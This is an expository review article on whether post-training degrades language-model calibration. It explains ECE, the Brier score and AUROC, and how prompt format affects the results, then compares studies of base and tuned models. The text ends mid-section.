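# Does post-training really damage calibration? Measurement effects and conflicting results in language models

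## How calibration is measured before and after tuning

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. The same idea applies to language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. If a model is well calibrated, its users know how far to trust an answer.

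Chat models are trained in two stages. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model. Post-training turns it into a "tuned model", an assistant that follows instructions and gives the kind of response people prefer. Many researchers report that post-training makes models overconfident. Others, who prompt the models differently or compute confidence and error in another way, find a smaller loss of calibration, no loss or even a gain. Judging between these results requires some knowledge of the training stages, the metrics and, above all, the choices evaluators make when measuring calibration.

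### From base model to tuned model

In pre-training, developers train the network to predict the next token, penalizing it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recall the standard result that this penalty is lowest, in expectation, only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. So in principle, pre-training pushes the model towards calibrated token probabilities. In practice, a network can overfit the penalty and become overconfident, as Guo and colleagues observed in image classifiers. A base model continues text, so after a question it may produce an answer or more questions.

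Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the training on pairs of instructions and good responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the penalty now applies to the response, given the instruction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the practice partly to collections such as FLAN and T0, which present many existing language tasks in one common format. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations by human labellers for the InstructGPT models.

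Preference tuning trains on judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ouyang and colleagues ran it, labellers ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The team then trained a reward model, a network that gives a response a single score, to predict which output the labellers would prefer. Finally it used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm) to adjust the language model towards responses with higher scores. The usual objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

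$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the SFT model it started from. The second term measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective, in which the best model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). They rearrange this solution to replace the reward with the ratio between the new model's probability and the old one's, and train directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Each update raises the probability of the preferred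 response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The solution also shows how strongly preference tuning can sharpen probabilities. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The objective reflects how often a response is correct only to the extent that the people who judged the responses cared about that.

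Current pipelines chain these stages and add others. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens and a stage for long documents. Post-training then uses SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking the output, such as a maths result. The midtraining mix deliberately includes instruction data and reasoning traces. The base model has therefore already been trained on material that an older base model would first have been trained on in post-training, which makes it a less clear baseline for before-and-after comparisons.

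Most developers release only the base model and the final model, and comparing the two cannot show which stage caused a difference. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B because their developers published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage. The recipes still differ, since OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus had reinforcement learning before DPO.

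### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct answer and P̂ the model's confidence. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The definition is about groups of predictions and has no meaning for a single one. It is also separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time: it is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are the wrong ones.

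No finite test can check the equation exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share the same value. Evaluators therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots that share against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that it can misrepresent a model's calibration when some bins are nearly empty.

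Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Guo and colleagues credit it to Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht's *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). With N predictions in M bins,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc the share of them that are correct and conf their average confidence. Take ten predictions and bins of width 0.2, of which three have anything in them:

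| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 (0.75) | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.70 | 1 of 2 (0.50) | 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.95 | 3 of 4 (0.75) | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.22. Over all ten predictions, the average confidence is 0.72 and the accuracy is 0.70, so using a single bin would give an ECE of only 0.02. The absolute value in the formula stops the underconfidence in the lowest bin from cancelling the overconfidence in the other two. Because it also removes the sign, a high ECE can come from too much confidence or too little. Anyone who interprets a rise in ECE as a rise in overconfidence needs to support that with the diagram, or at least the average confidence.

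### Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence f and the outcome o, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score gives a right answer at confidence 0.9 a penalty of 0.01 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.81. It needs no bins, and it is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. ECE lacks this property because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy pushes ECE towards zero. But the Brier score also reflects things other than calibration, so a model that gets more answers right can have a better Brier score and worse calibration. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) makes the general point that proper scoring rules do not measure calibration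 directly.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination: the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the confidences. Here are two models that each answer four questions and get two right:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
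|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.466 |
| Model Y | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

A model can be badly calibrated even if it gives every correct answer a higher confidence score than any wrong one. Some rescaling of the scores could fix its calibration. A model can also be perfectly calibrated while its confidence is useless for finding errors, and no rescaling would change that.

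Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense motivate calibration with two models that are both right 90% of the time, where the better one has lower confidence when it is wrong. Strictly, this requires discrimination as well, since a model with 90% accuracy and 0.9 confidence in every answer is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

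### One question, from prompt to bin

Much of the evidence on base and tuned models comes from multiple-choice tests, particularly MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Suppose one question is "Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?", with the options Venus (A), Mercury (B), Mars (C) and Earth (D). The steps below use invented numbers and follow the set-ups in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026).

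1. The evaluator writes the prompt: a line that announces a multiple-choice question, the question itself, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The next token should then be a letter. *Choice:* the wording, and the form of the labels. He and colleagues ran both "A" and "(A)". With "(A)" the model has to produce an opening bracket before the letter, so the evaluator can read off separately how likely the model is to answer in this form at all.

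2. Solved examples may go in front of the question. A prompt without any is zero-shot and a prompt with a few is few-shot. The examples show the model the task and also the form of the answer, with no change to its weights. *Choice:* how many examples, and which. He and colleagues used none and five; Zhu and colleagues used five on MMLU.

3. For a tuned model, the evaluator may wrap everything in the chat template, the special tokens and role labels that mark user and assistant turns in the model's training data. In the version of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues the question sits in the user's turn and "Answer:" opens the assistant's. *Choice:* whether to use the template, given that the base model normally goes without one.

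4. The model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Say that B gets 0.54, C 0.12, D 0.08 and A 0.06. The remaining 0.20 lies on tokens that would open some other kind of response, such as "The" or "Mercury". *Choice:* what to count as confidence. It can be the probability of the letter, the probability of the option's full text, or a percentage that the model states when asked. An evaluator who settles on letters must still decide between the raw probability of B (0.54) and its share of the probability on valid letters (0.54 / 0.80 = 0.675).

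5. The letter with the highest probability, B, counts as the model's answer, and the answer key marks it as right. *Choice:* whether only this chosen answer enters the ECE, as in the work of He and colleagues, or whether all four options enter with a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark each, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do.

6. The evaluator puts the prediction into a bin, repeats the procedure for the remaining questions and computes the ECE. With ten bins of equal width, the raw confidence of 0.54 belongs in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 and the normalised 0.675 in the next one up. *Choice:* the number and edges of the bins, whether to report ECE or another metric, and whether to rescale the confidences first, for instance by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number.

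Even with only two options at each of the six steps, there are 64 possible tests, and an author could report the result of any of them as the model's calibration error on MMLU.

### Two readings of a rise in ECE

A tuned model may have a higher ECE than its base model on such a test for one of two reasons. Training may have changed how the model spreads probability over the candidate answers, so that its probabilities fit its accuracy less well. Or the test may suit the tuned model less well than the base model, so that the higher ECE reflects this mismatch.

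He and colleagues give a formula that makes the difference concrete. They split the probability of a response y to a question x into two factors,

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

where F is the format of the response, for example "start directly with a letter". They call the uncertainty in p(F|x) format uncertainty, and the uncertainty in p(y|x,F), which concerns the choice among the candidates once the format is settled, answer uncertainty. In the planet question, the raw confidence of 0.54 is the product of 0.675 (the share of B among the letters) and 0.80 (the probability of answering with a letter at all).

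Suppose a test consists of questions like this one, and both checkpoints are right 67.5% of the time and give the chosen letter 67.5% of the probability they put on letters. The base model, after five solved examples, puts 0.99 of its total probability on letters. The tuned model, without its chat template, puts only 0.80 there because it tends to open with a sentence. Measured on raw letter probabilities, the base model's confidence is 0.668 and its ECE is 0.007, while the tuned model's confidence is 0.54 and its ECE is 0.135. ECE rises twentyfold even though the two models are equally uncertain about the answers. If instead both models put 0.99 on letters and the tuned model gives 90% of that to its chosen letter, at the same accuracy, its confidence is 0.891 and its ECE is 0.216 because the model itself has become overconfident.

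A mismatch can also make real damage from tuning look small, or even like an improvement, if the zero-shot prompt suits the base model poorly and so raises its ECE.

An evaluator can try to separate the effect of training from the effect of prompt format by changing one at a time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues test the base model without a chat template, the tuned model without one, and the tuned model with one. Comparing the two models without the template isolates the effect of training, and comparing the tuned model with and without it isolates the effect of format. The weakness of this design is that the tuned model without a template receives input in a form that its post-training did not prepare it for. Giving each model the input that suits it best avoids this problem, but then the model and the input change together.

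Dividing by the total probability of the valid letters removes the format factor in the formula above, but an unfamiliar prompt might also change how the model divides its probability among those letters. In a single test, that would look exactly like an effect of training. A gap that stays roughly the same size across several reasonable prompts and ways of reading confidence is therefore much better evidence that the model changed than a large gap in one test. If the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear, measurement effects and a change in the model may each account for part of it.

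## The view that post-training damages calibration

Many researchers believe the higher calibration error measured in tuned models reflects real damage from post-training. They think pre-training gives a model probabilities that roughly match how often it is right, and post-training then raises those probabilities without making the model right more often. The first evidence came from brief comparisons in two company reports, and studies of open models have since added to it.

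### Two early reports

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic's models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Most of the work concerns base models. The team gave the model each question with lettered options and took the probability it assigned to a label such as "(B)" as its confidence in that option. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, on the varied tasks of BIG-bench and even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

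In what they call a "quick experiment", Kadavath and colleagues also drew calibration curves for versions of these base models that they had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Their reliability diagrams normally include every option, not only the chosen one, and put the same number of predictions in each bin. The tuned models looked badly miscalibrated on all three tests shown, though the team reported only curves for this result, without an ECE. They had expected this because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Dividing the logits by 2.5 largely corrected the curves, but the team warned that more intensive training might do damage that this adjustment cannot undo.

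OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes calibration plots for the pre-trained and post-trained GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU, with the post-trained model labelled "ppo". For each question, OpenAI took the model's log-probability for each of the letters A, B, C and D. It then sorted all the options into bins by confidence and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

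This is an all-option ECE, which is usually smaller than a top-answer ECE. If a model is overconfident in its chosen answer by some amount and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other three options, the all-option ECE is half that amount, so 0.074 could correspond to a top-answer error of about 0.15. OpenAI also found that the base and RLHF versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions of the exams it tried. If the same is true of the MMLU subset, the tenfold rise in ECE must come from a change in the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

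Outside researchers cannot rerun this comparison because they would need the letter probabilities of the pre-trained GPT-4, and OpenAI has never published that model's weights. The report does not disclose the model's size, training data or training method. For the plots, it also omits the list of questions in the subset, the number of bins and the number of solved examples in the prompt. Outside researchers have mostly had to work with the tuned model alone. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), for instance, tests GPT-4, ChatGPT, two Claude models and Llama-2-70B-Chat, all of them tuned, so it cannot compare calibration before and after post-training.

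Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Why training might have this effect

By 2024, a paper could open with this view as a premise. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) begin *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* by stating that pre-training yields well-calibrated probabilities and that RLHF degrades them significantly.

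One explanation is that the next-token loss in pre-training and SFT is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, whereas the DPO loss is not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this difference on three related models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version is significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions are better calibrated. The paper measures confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than in an answer letter, so it is a useful check on the multiple-choice results.

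If this explanation is right, the damage to calibration comes from preference tuning rather than from post-training as a whole. Comparing only the base and final models cannot confirm this.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense offer an explanation based on incentives. Developers optimise what they measure, and few measure calibration. Following Kalai and colleagues (2025), they add that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1, compared with 0 for abstaining, so a model that always guesses scores best. This explains why developers might end up with models that rarely abstain. It is less clear why it would inflate the probability a model gives to an answer letter on a multiple-choice test where it has to choose one anyway.

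### Comparisons on open models

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports the largest losses. It compares base models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families with their official tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four.

The prompt includes five solved examples and follows the conventions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The team ran the tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for scoring models on benchmarks, but did not normalise accuracy as the leaderboard does. They do not state the number of bins, the number of questions or whether the tuned models received their chat template. The ECE must be the top-answer kind, because an all-option ECE cannot exceed 0.2 with ten options.

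| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | Tuned accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% → 14.2% | 0.07 → 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% → 28.1% | 0.06 → 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% → 32.8% | 0.04 → 0.47 | 0.80 |
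| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 | 0.88 |

In every pair, accuracy changes by at most three percentage points, while ECE becomes at least five times as large. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives the tuned model's average confidence if it is overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, the tuned Gemma-3-4B has an average confidence of about 94%, while its accuracy is 30%.

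Hu and colleagues tested Gemma models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without giving them solved examples. The models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after post-training, while the accuracy of the 4B, 12B and 27B models changed by only about one point. For these models, then, the rise in ECE reflects a rise in overconfidence.

The paper describes the rise as an order of magnitude, which is too strong as a general rule. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which the team added as a further check, the figure on MMLU-Pro roughly triples, from 0.059 to 0.191, while accuracy improves from 32.7% to 37.7%.

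Hu and colleagues also blended the weights of each base model with those of its tuned version. For Gemma-3-12B, ECE on MMLU-Pro climbs steadily, from 0.024 in the base model to 0.265 at an even blend and 0.533 in the tuned model. This looks like a dose-response relationship, but Llama-3.1-8B does not fit it. A blend with 90% tuned weights has an ECE of 0.064, barely above the base model's, while the fully tuned model jumps to 0.191 at the same accuracy. Perhaps the last 10% of the change in weights does most of the harm. But the jump could also appear if the released tuned model received a different prompt from the blends, which is hard to rule out without knowing how the team handled chat templates.

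Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compare three model pairs on MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They measure confidence in two ways. For likelihood confidence, they apply a softmax to the harness's scores for the candidate answers. For stated confidence, they show the model the question and the answer it selected, and ask for the probability, from 0 to 1, that this answer is correct. They compute both ECEs with ten equal-width bins. The CommonsenseQA sample has 1,200 questions, but the paper does not report the counts for the other two tests or the number of solved examples.

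| Model and test | Accuracy, base → tuned | Likelihood ECE | Average stated confidence | Stated-confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6% → 81.6% | 0.069 → 0.113 | 49.6% → 60.4% | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.044 → 0.213 | 59.8% → 68.7% | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2% → 82.5% | 0.016 → 0.127 | 27.4% → 39.0% | 0.591 → 0.470 |
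| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1% → 83.4% | 0.084 → 0.102 | 76.6% → 93.8% | 0.108 → 0.119 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.012 → 0.223 | 84.9% → 91.5% | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4% → 69.2% | 0.051 → 0.152 | 47.9% → 92.2% | 0.249 → 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 0.080 → 0.085 | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.005 → 0.059 | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.166 → 0.237 |
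| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 0.077 → 0.115 | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.240 → 0.159 |

The likelihood ECE rises in all nine rows. Llama's rise on ARC-Easy, 0.005, is too small to mean much, because with 1,200 questions the sampling error in the accuracy alone would be about 0.011. The other eight rises are larger. Mistral on MMLU is the clearest case, because its ECE rises from 0.012 to 0.223 while its accuracy hardly changes.

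Proskurina and colleagues also report the entropy of the option probabilities, scaled so that 1 means an even spread and 0 means all the probability is on one option. For Mistral on MMLU, it falls from 0.680 to 0.328. Because the softmax covers only the answer options, this drop shows that probability has become more concentrated among them, and a tuned model's tendency to begin its reply with a sentence cannot directly explain it.

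There is some doubt about what these probabilities are, because the paper calls the harness scores "normalized" log-likelihoods and does not say whether the candidates were letters or full texts. If the scores were divided by option length, the softmax probabilities for long options would be flatter than the model's own, though single letters would not have this problem.

Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies, and their results together make a stronger case than either set alone. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the base model's average confidence must lie between 0.37 and 0.50 on MMLU-Pro, where it is right 44% of the time, and between 0.74 and 0.88 on ARC-Easy, where it is right 81% of the time. Its confidence is therefore lower on the harder test. If the tuned model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is 0.88 on MMLU-Pro, 0.93 on both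 MMLU and ARC-Easy, and 0.95 on CommonsenseQA. Its average confidence would then vary by only 0.07 across the four tests, while its accuracy ranges from 43% to 82.5%.

The same arithmetic explains why the loss of calibration varies so much between tests. A model that is right 82% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 0.18 on average, so overconfidence can rise much less on ARC-Easy than on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy is lower.

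### How much the agreement counts for

The view is appealing largely because studies have found the same pattern in models from different developers. Anthropic reported it in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, each in its own models. Later studies found it in models from Google, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral AI, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These developers use different data and training methods, and a bug in one evaluation could not have produced all of the results. Hu and colleagues conclude that the loss of calibration seems inherent in current instruction tuning, by which they mean post-training in general.

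This reasoning works well against errors that differ between studies, but not against errors that the studies share. Suppose that study i reports a rise in ECE of

$$\Delta_i = d_i + s + e_i$$

where d_i is the real change in the model, s is an effect of a test method common to all the studies, and e_i is whatever is peculiar to study i. With more studies the e_i tend to average out, but s stays exactly as large as it was.

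The studies overlap in their benchmarks and models. OpenAI's comparison uses MMLU, Proskurina and colleagues found the largest likelihood losses for Qwen and Mistral on MMLU, and Hu and colleagues' main table uses MMLU-Pro. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses MMLU, for reliability diagrams of Llama-3.1-8B and versions of it tuned with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. All three recent studies include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so they agree partly because they measured the same models.

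The methods overlap too. Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI both read confidence from option labels, and the later studies also score a fixed list of candidates rather than an answer the model writes itself. All the studies sort predictions into bins. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, all earlier work also tested tuned models only in the chat format.

A shared method can explain the finding only if it raises the tuned model's ECE or lowers the base model's. Five solved questions in the prompt might do either, since they may suit the base model better. Random noise in the bins is a much less likely explanation. ECE takes absolute values, so chance deviations in either direction increase it, especially when the true error is close to zero. Small samples therefore make a well-calibrated base model look worse and narrow the gap between the two models.

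Evidence from different kinds of tests is more informative, and it is mixed. The DPO result in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* supports the view without relying on answer letters. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) suggests otherwise for models that take images as well as text. It tests Qwen-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5 on questions about pictures, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration worsened on some datasets but more often improved. The earlier LLaVA checkpoints had already been through a first stage of multimodal training, so the comparison is not quite between a base model and an assistant. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning always damages calibration.

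The stated confidences in the study by Proskurina and colleagues also break the pattern, on the same models and questions. After post-training, their ECE falls in six of the nine rows, while average stated confidence rises in all nine. The base Qwen2.5-7B had an average stated confidence of 27% on CommonsenseQA but an accuracy of 85%, so higher confidence would bring it closer to its accuracy. On the same test, Llama-3.1-8B went from 24 points below its accuracy to 15 points above it, and its ECE improved even though it had become overconfident. In this study, then, post-training consistently raises confidence, and whether ECE gets worse depends on how far the base model's confidence was below its accuracy.

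## The view that tuning can leave calibration intact or improve it

Some researchers find the claim that post-training hurts calibration too general, because "post-training" covers many datasets and several algorithms, and can mean a few hundred training steps or a long chain of stages. Some tuned models have kept their base model's calibration, and on some tests tuning has improved it.

A fall in ECE needs as much scrutiny as a rise. It can come from higher confidence in a model that started out underconfident, as with some of the stated confidences in the study by Proskurina and colleagues. It can also come from higher accuracy. A model that is overconfident in every bin, with an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60, has an ECE of 0.20. If training raises its accuracy to 0.70 without changing its confidence, the ECE halves. Users benefit from the higher accuracy, but the model's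 confidence hasn't fallen, and the original gap would remain on a test where training did not raise accuracy. The baseline also matters, because a tuned model can be better calibrated than another tuned model but worse than its own base model.

### One base model tuned in several ways

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B in several ways and measured its calibration after each pass through the training data. The model is far behind current ones, but the study is still useful because it varies the data and the training method separately.

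The team used two datasets for instruction tuning. Alpaca has 52,000 instructions with responses, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and the team took 11,000 single-turn English exchanges from it. The team sampled both datasets to the same size to compare them fairly.

They also compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The added weights form pairs of narrow matrices, and the product of each pair is added to an original weight matrix. At rank 8, which the team used for instruction tuning, LoRA trains 65,536 weights for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million.

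In the first test, for general text, the model predicted the next token at a random position in documents from the Pile, a large English corpus. In the second, for factual knowledge, it predicted the first token of names in Wikipedia passages. The third test was MMLU with five solved examples.

Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and fine-tuning on OpenAssistant harmed it less. LoRA gave better calibration than full fine-tuning on all three tests, and with LoRA further epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated after one epoch than LLaMA itself, and so was the model tuned on Alpaca with LoRA. With full fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, ECE rose quickly in the later epochs. Accuracy stayed roughly stable throughout, so it explains little of the change in calibration.

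Zhu and colleagues suggest that calibration improved in the first epoch because the model became better at following instructions. If so, tuning may have made the model better suited to the test without improving how it judged the answers. The later rise in calibration error is harder to explain this way, because more training should not make a model less calibrated once it has learned the answer format.

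The team suggests that diversity explains the difference between the datasets. When they compared the meanings of the responses, OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread, while Alpaca's formed dense clusters. They call this explanation mostly intuition, and the datasets differ in other ways. For example, text from a model is probably more predictable than text from thousands of volunteers, and training on predictable text would itself raise token probabilities.

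Most surprisingly, Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF did not significantly raise ECE. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's rankings of responses to Alpaca instructions, then ran PPO for three epochs on the model they had already tuned on Alpaca. More epochs of PPO did not make ECE worse.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The PPO stage used LoRA, which had limited the damage during instruction tuning. Its learning rate was about a twentieth of the rate used for LoRA instruction tuning, and the team does not report how much the reward improved, so PPO may have changed the model very little. Instruction tuning had also damaged the model's calibration before PPO began, so the result shows that PPO need not add to existing damage, but not how it would affect a well-calibrated model.

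### Where in training confidence rises

He et al. tested checkpoints from each stage of two public pipelines on MMLU without solved examples, using "(A)" labels and the raw probability of the letter. AlpacaFarm tunes LLaMA-7B with SFT and then PPO, and Zephyr tunes Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO.

In the AlpacaFarm pipeline, average confidence rose at both stages. In Zephyr, confidence stayed level during SFT and then rose sharply with DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. This fits the finding in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that SFT did less harm than DPO, though that paper also used versions of Mistral-7B, so the two results are not fully independent.

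SFT can leave calibration intact, at least for one model on one test. But the two studies disagree about preference tuning. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning damaged calibration and found no damage from PPO, while He and colleagues found that preference tuning raised confidence in both pipelines.

The algorithm and the base model could both explain the difference for Zephyr. AlpacaFarm is harder to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' result, because both studies start from LLaMA-7B, use instructions generated in a similar way and then apply PPO. However, their preference data differ, and Zhu and colleagues trained only LoRA weights. The tests also differ, because He and colleagues gave no solved examples. An increase in raw letter probability could therefore partly reflect a stronger tendency to answer with a letter. The "(A)" labels should limit this effect, since the prompt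 already ends with the opening bracket.

Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that LoRA alone does not protect a model. They used it to train LLaMA-7B on a trivial multiple-choice task, in which a question names an English word and the model picks the option containing it. The base model got 70% of these questions right. The team then separated learning the form of the answer from learning which answer to choose:

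| Training | What the model learns from | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on format | The opening bracket only | Close to the base model with solved examples |
| SFT on choice | The letter only | Overconfident |
| DPO on format | Pairs with the same letter, such as "(A)" preferred to "It's (A)" | Close to the base model with solved examples |
| DPO on choice | Pairs with the same format and different letters | Most overconfident |

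Training on a mix of format and choice also made the model overconfident. DPO on format raised accuracy on the trivial task from 70% to 96% while preserving calibration on MMLU, so a preference-tuning algorithm does not have to damage calibration.

The versions trained on choice, alone or mixed with format, learned the trivial task almost perfectly. A model that always answers correctly is well calibrated if it gives its answers a probability near 1, but these versions presumably kept that confidence on MMLU, where they are often wrong. That would also help explain Zhu and colleagues' PPO result, since their reward applied to free-text responses and never directly to answer letters.

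This experiment is probably the best evidence that the effect on calibration depends on what the training teaches. The result is harder to apply in practice, because the better response in real preference data usually differs from the worse one in both form and content. He and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate form from content for open-ended questions.

They also found cases in which a tuned model had a lower ECE than its base model. This happened when the base model was underconfident without solved examples in the prompt. Adding examples could correct the base model's confidence, and the tuned model's apparent advantage then sometimes disappeared, as on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

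### Outcomes that are hard to predict

On a test like MMLU, every question has one right answer, so a model that knows the subject should be confident. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) instead gave models descriptions of real respondents to a US census survey and asked, for example, whether a person with a given age, education and job earned more than $50,000 a year. Two people with the same description can have different incomes, so a calibrated model often has to give a middling probability, however much it knows.

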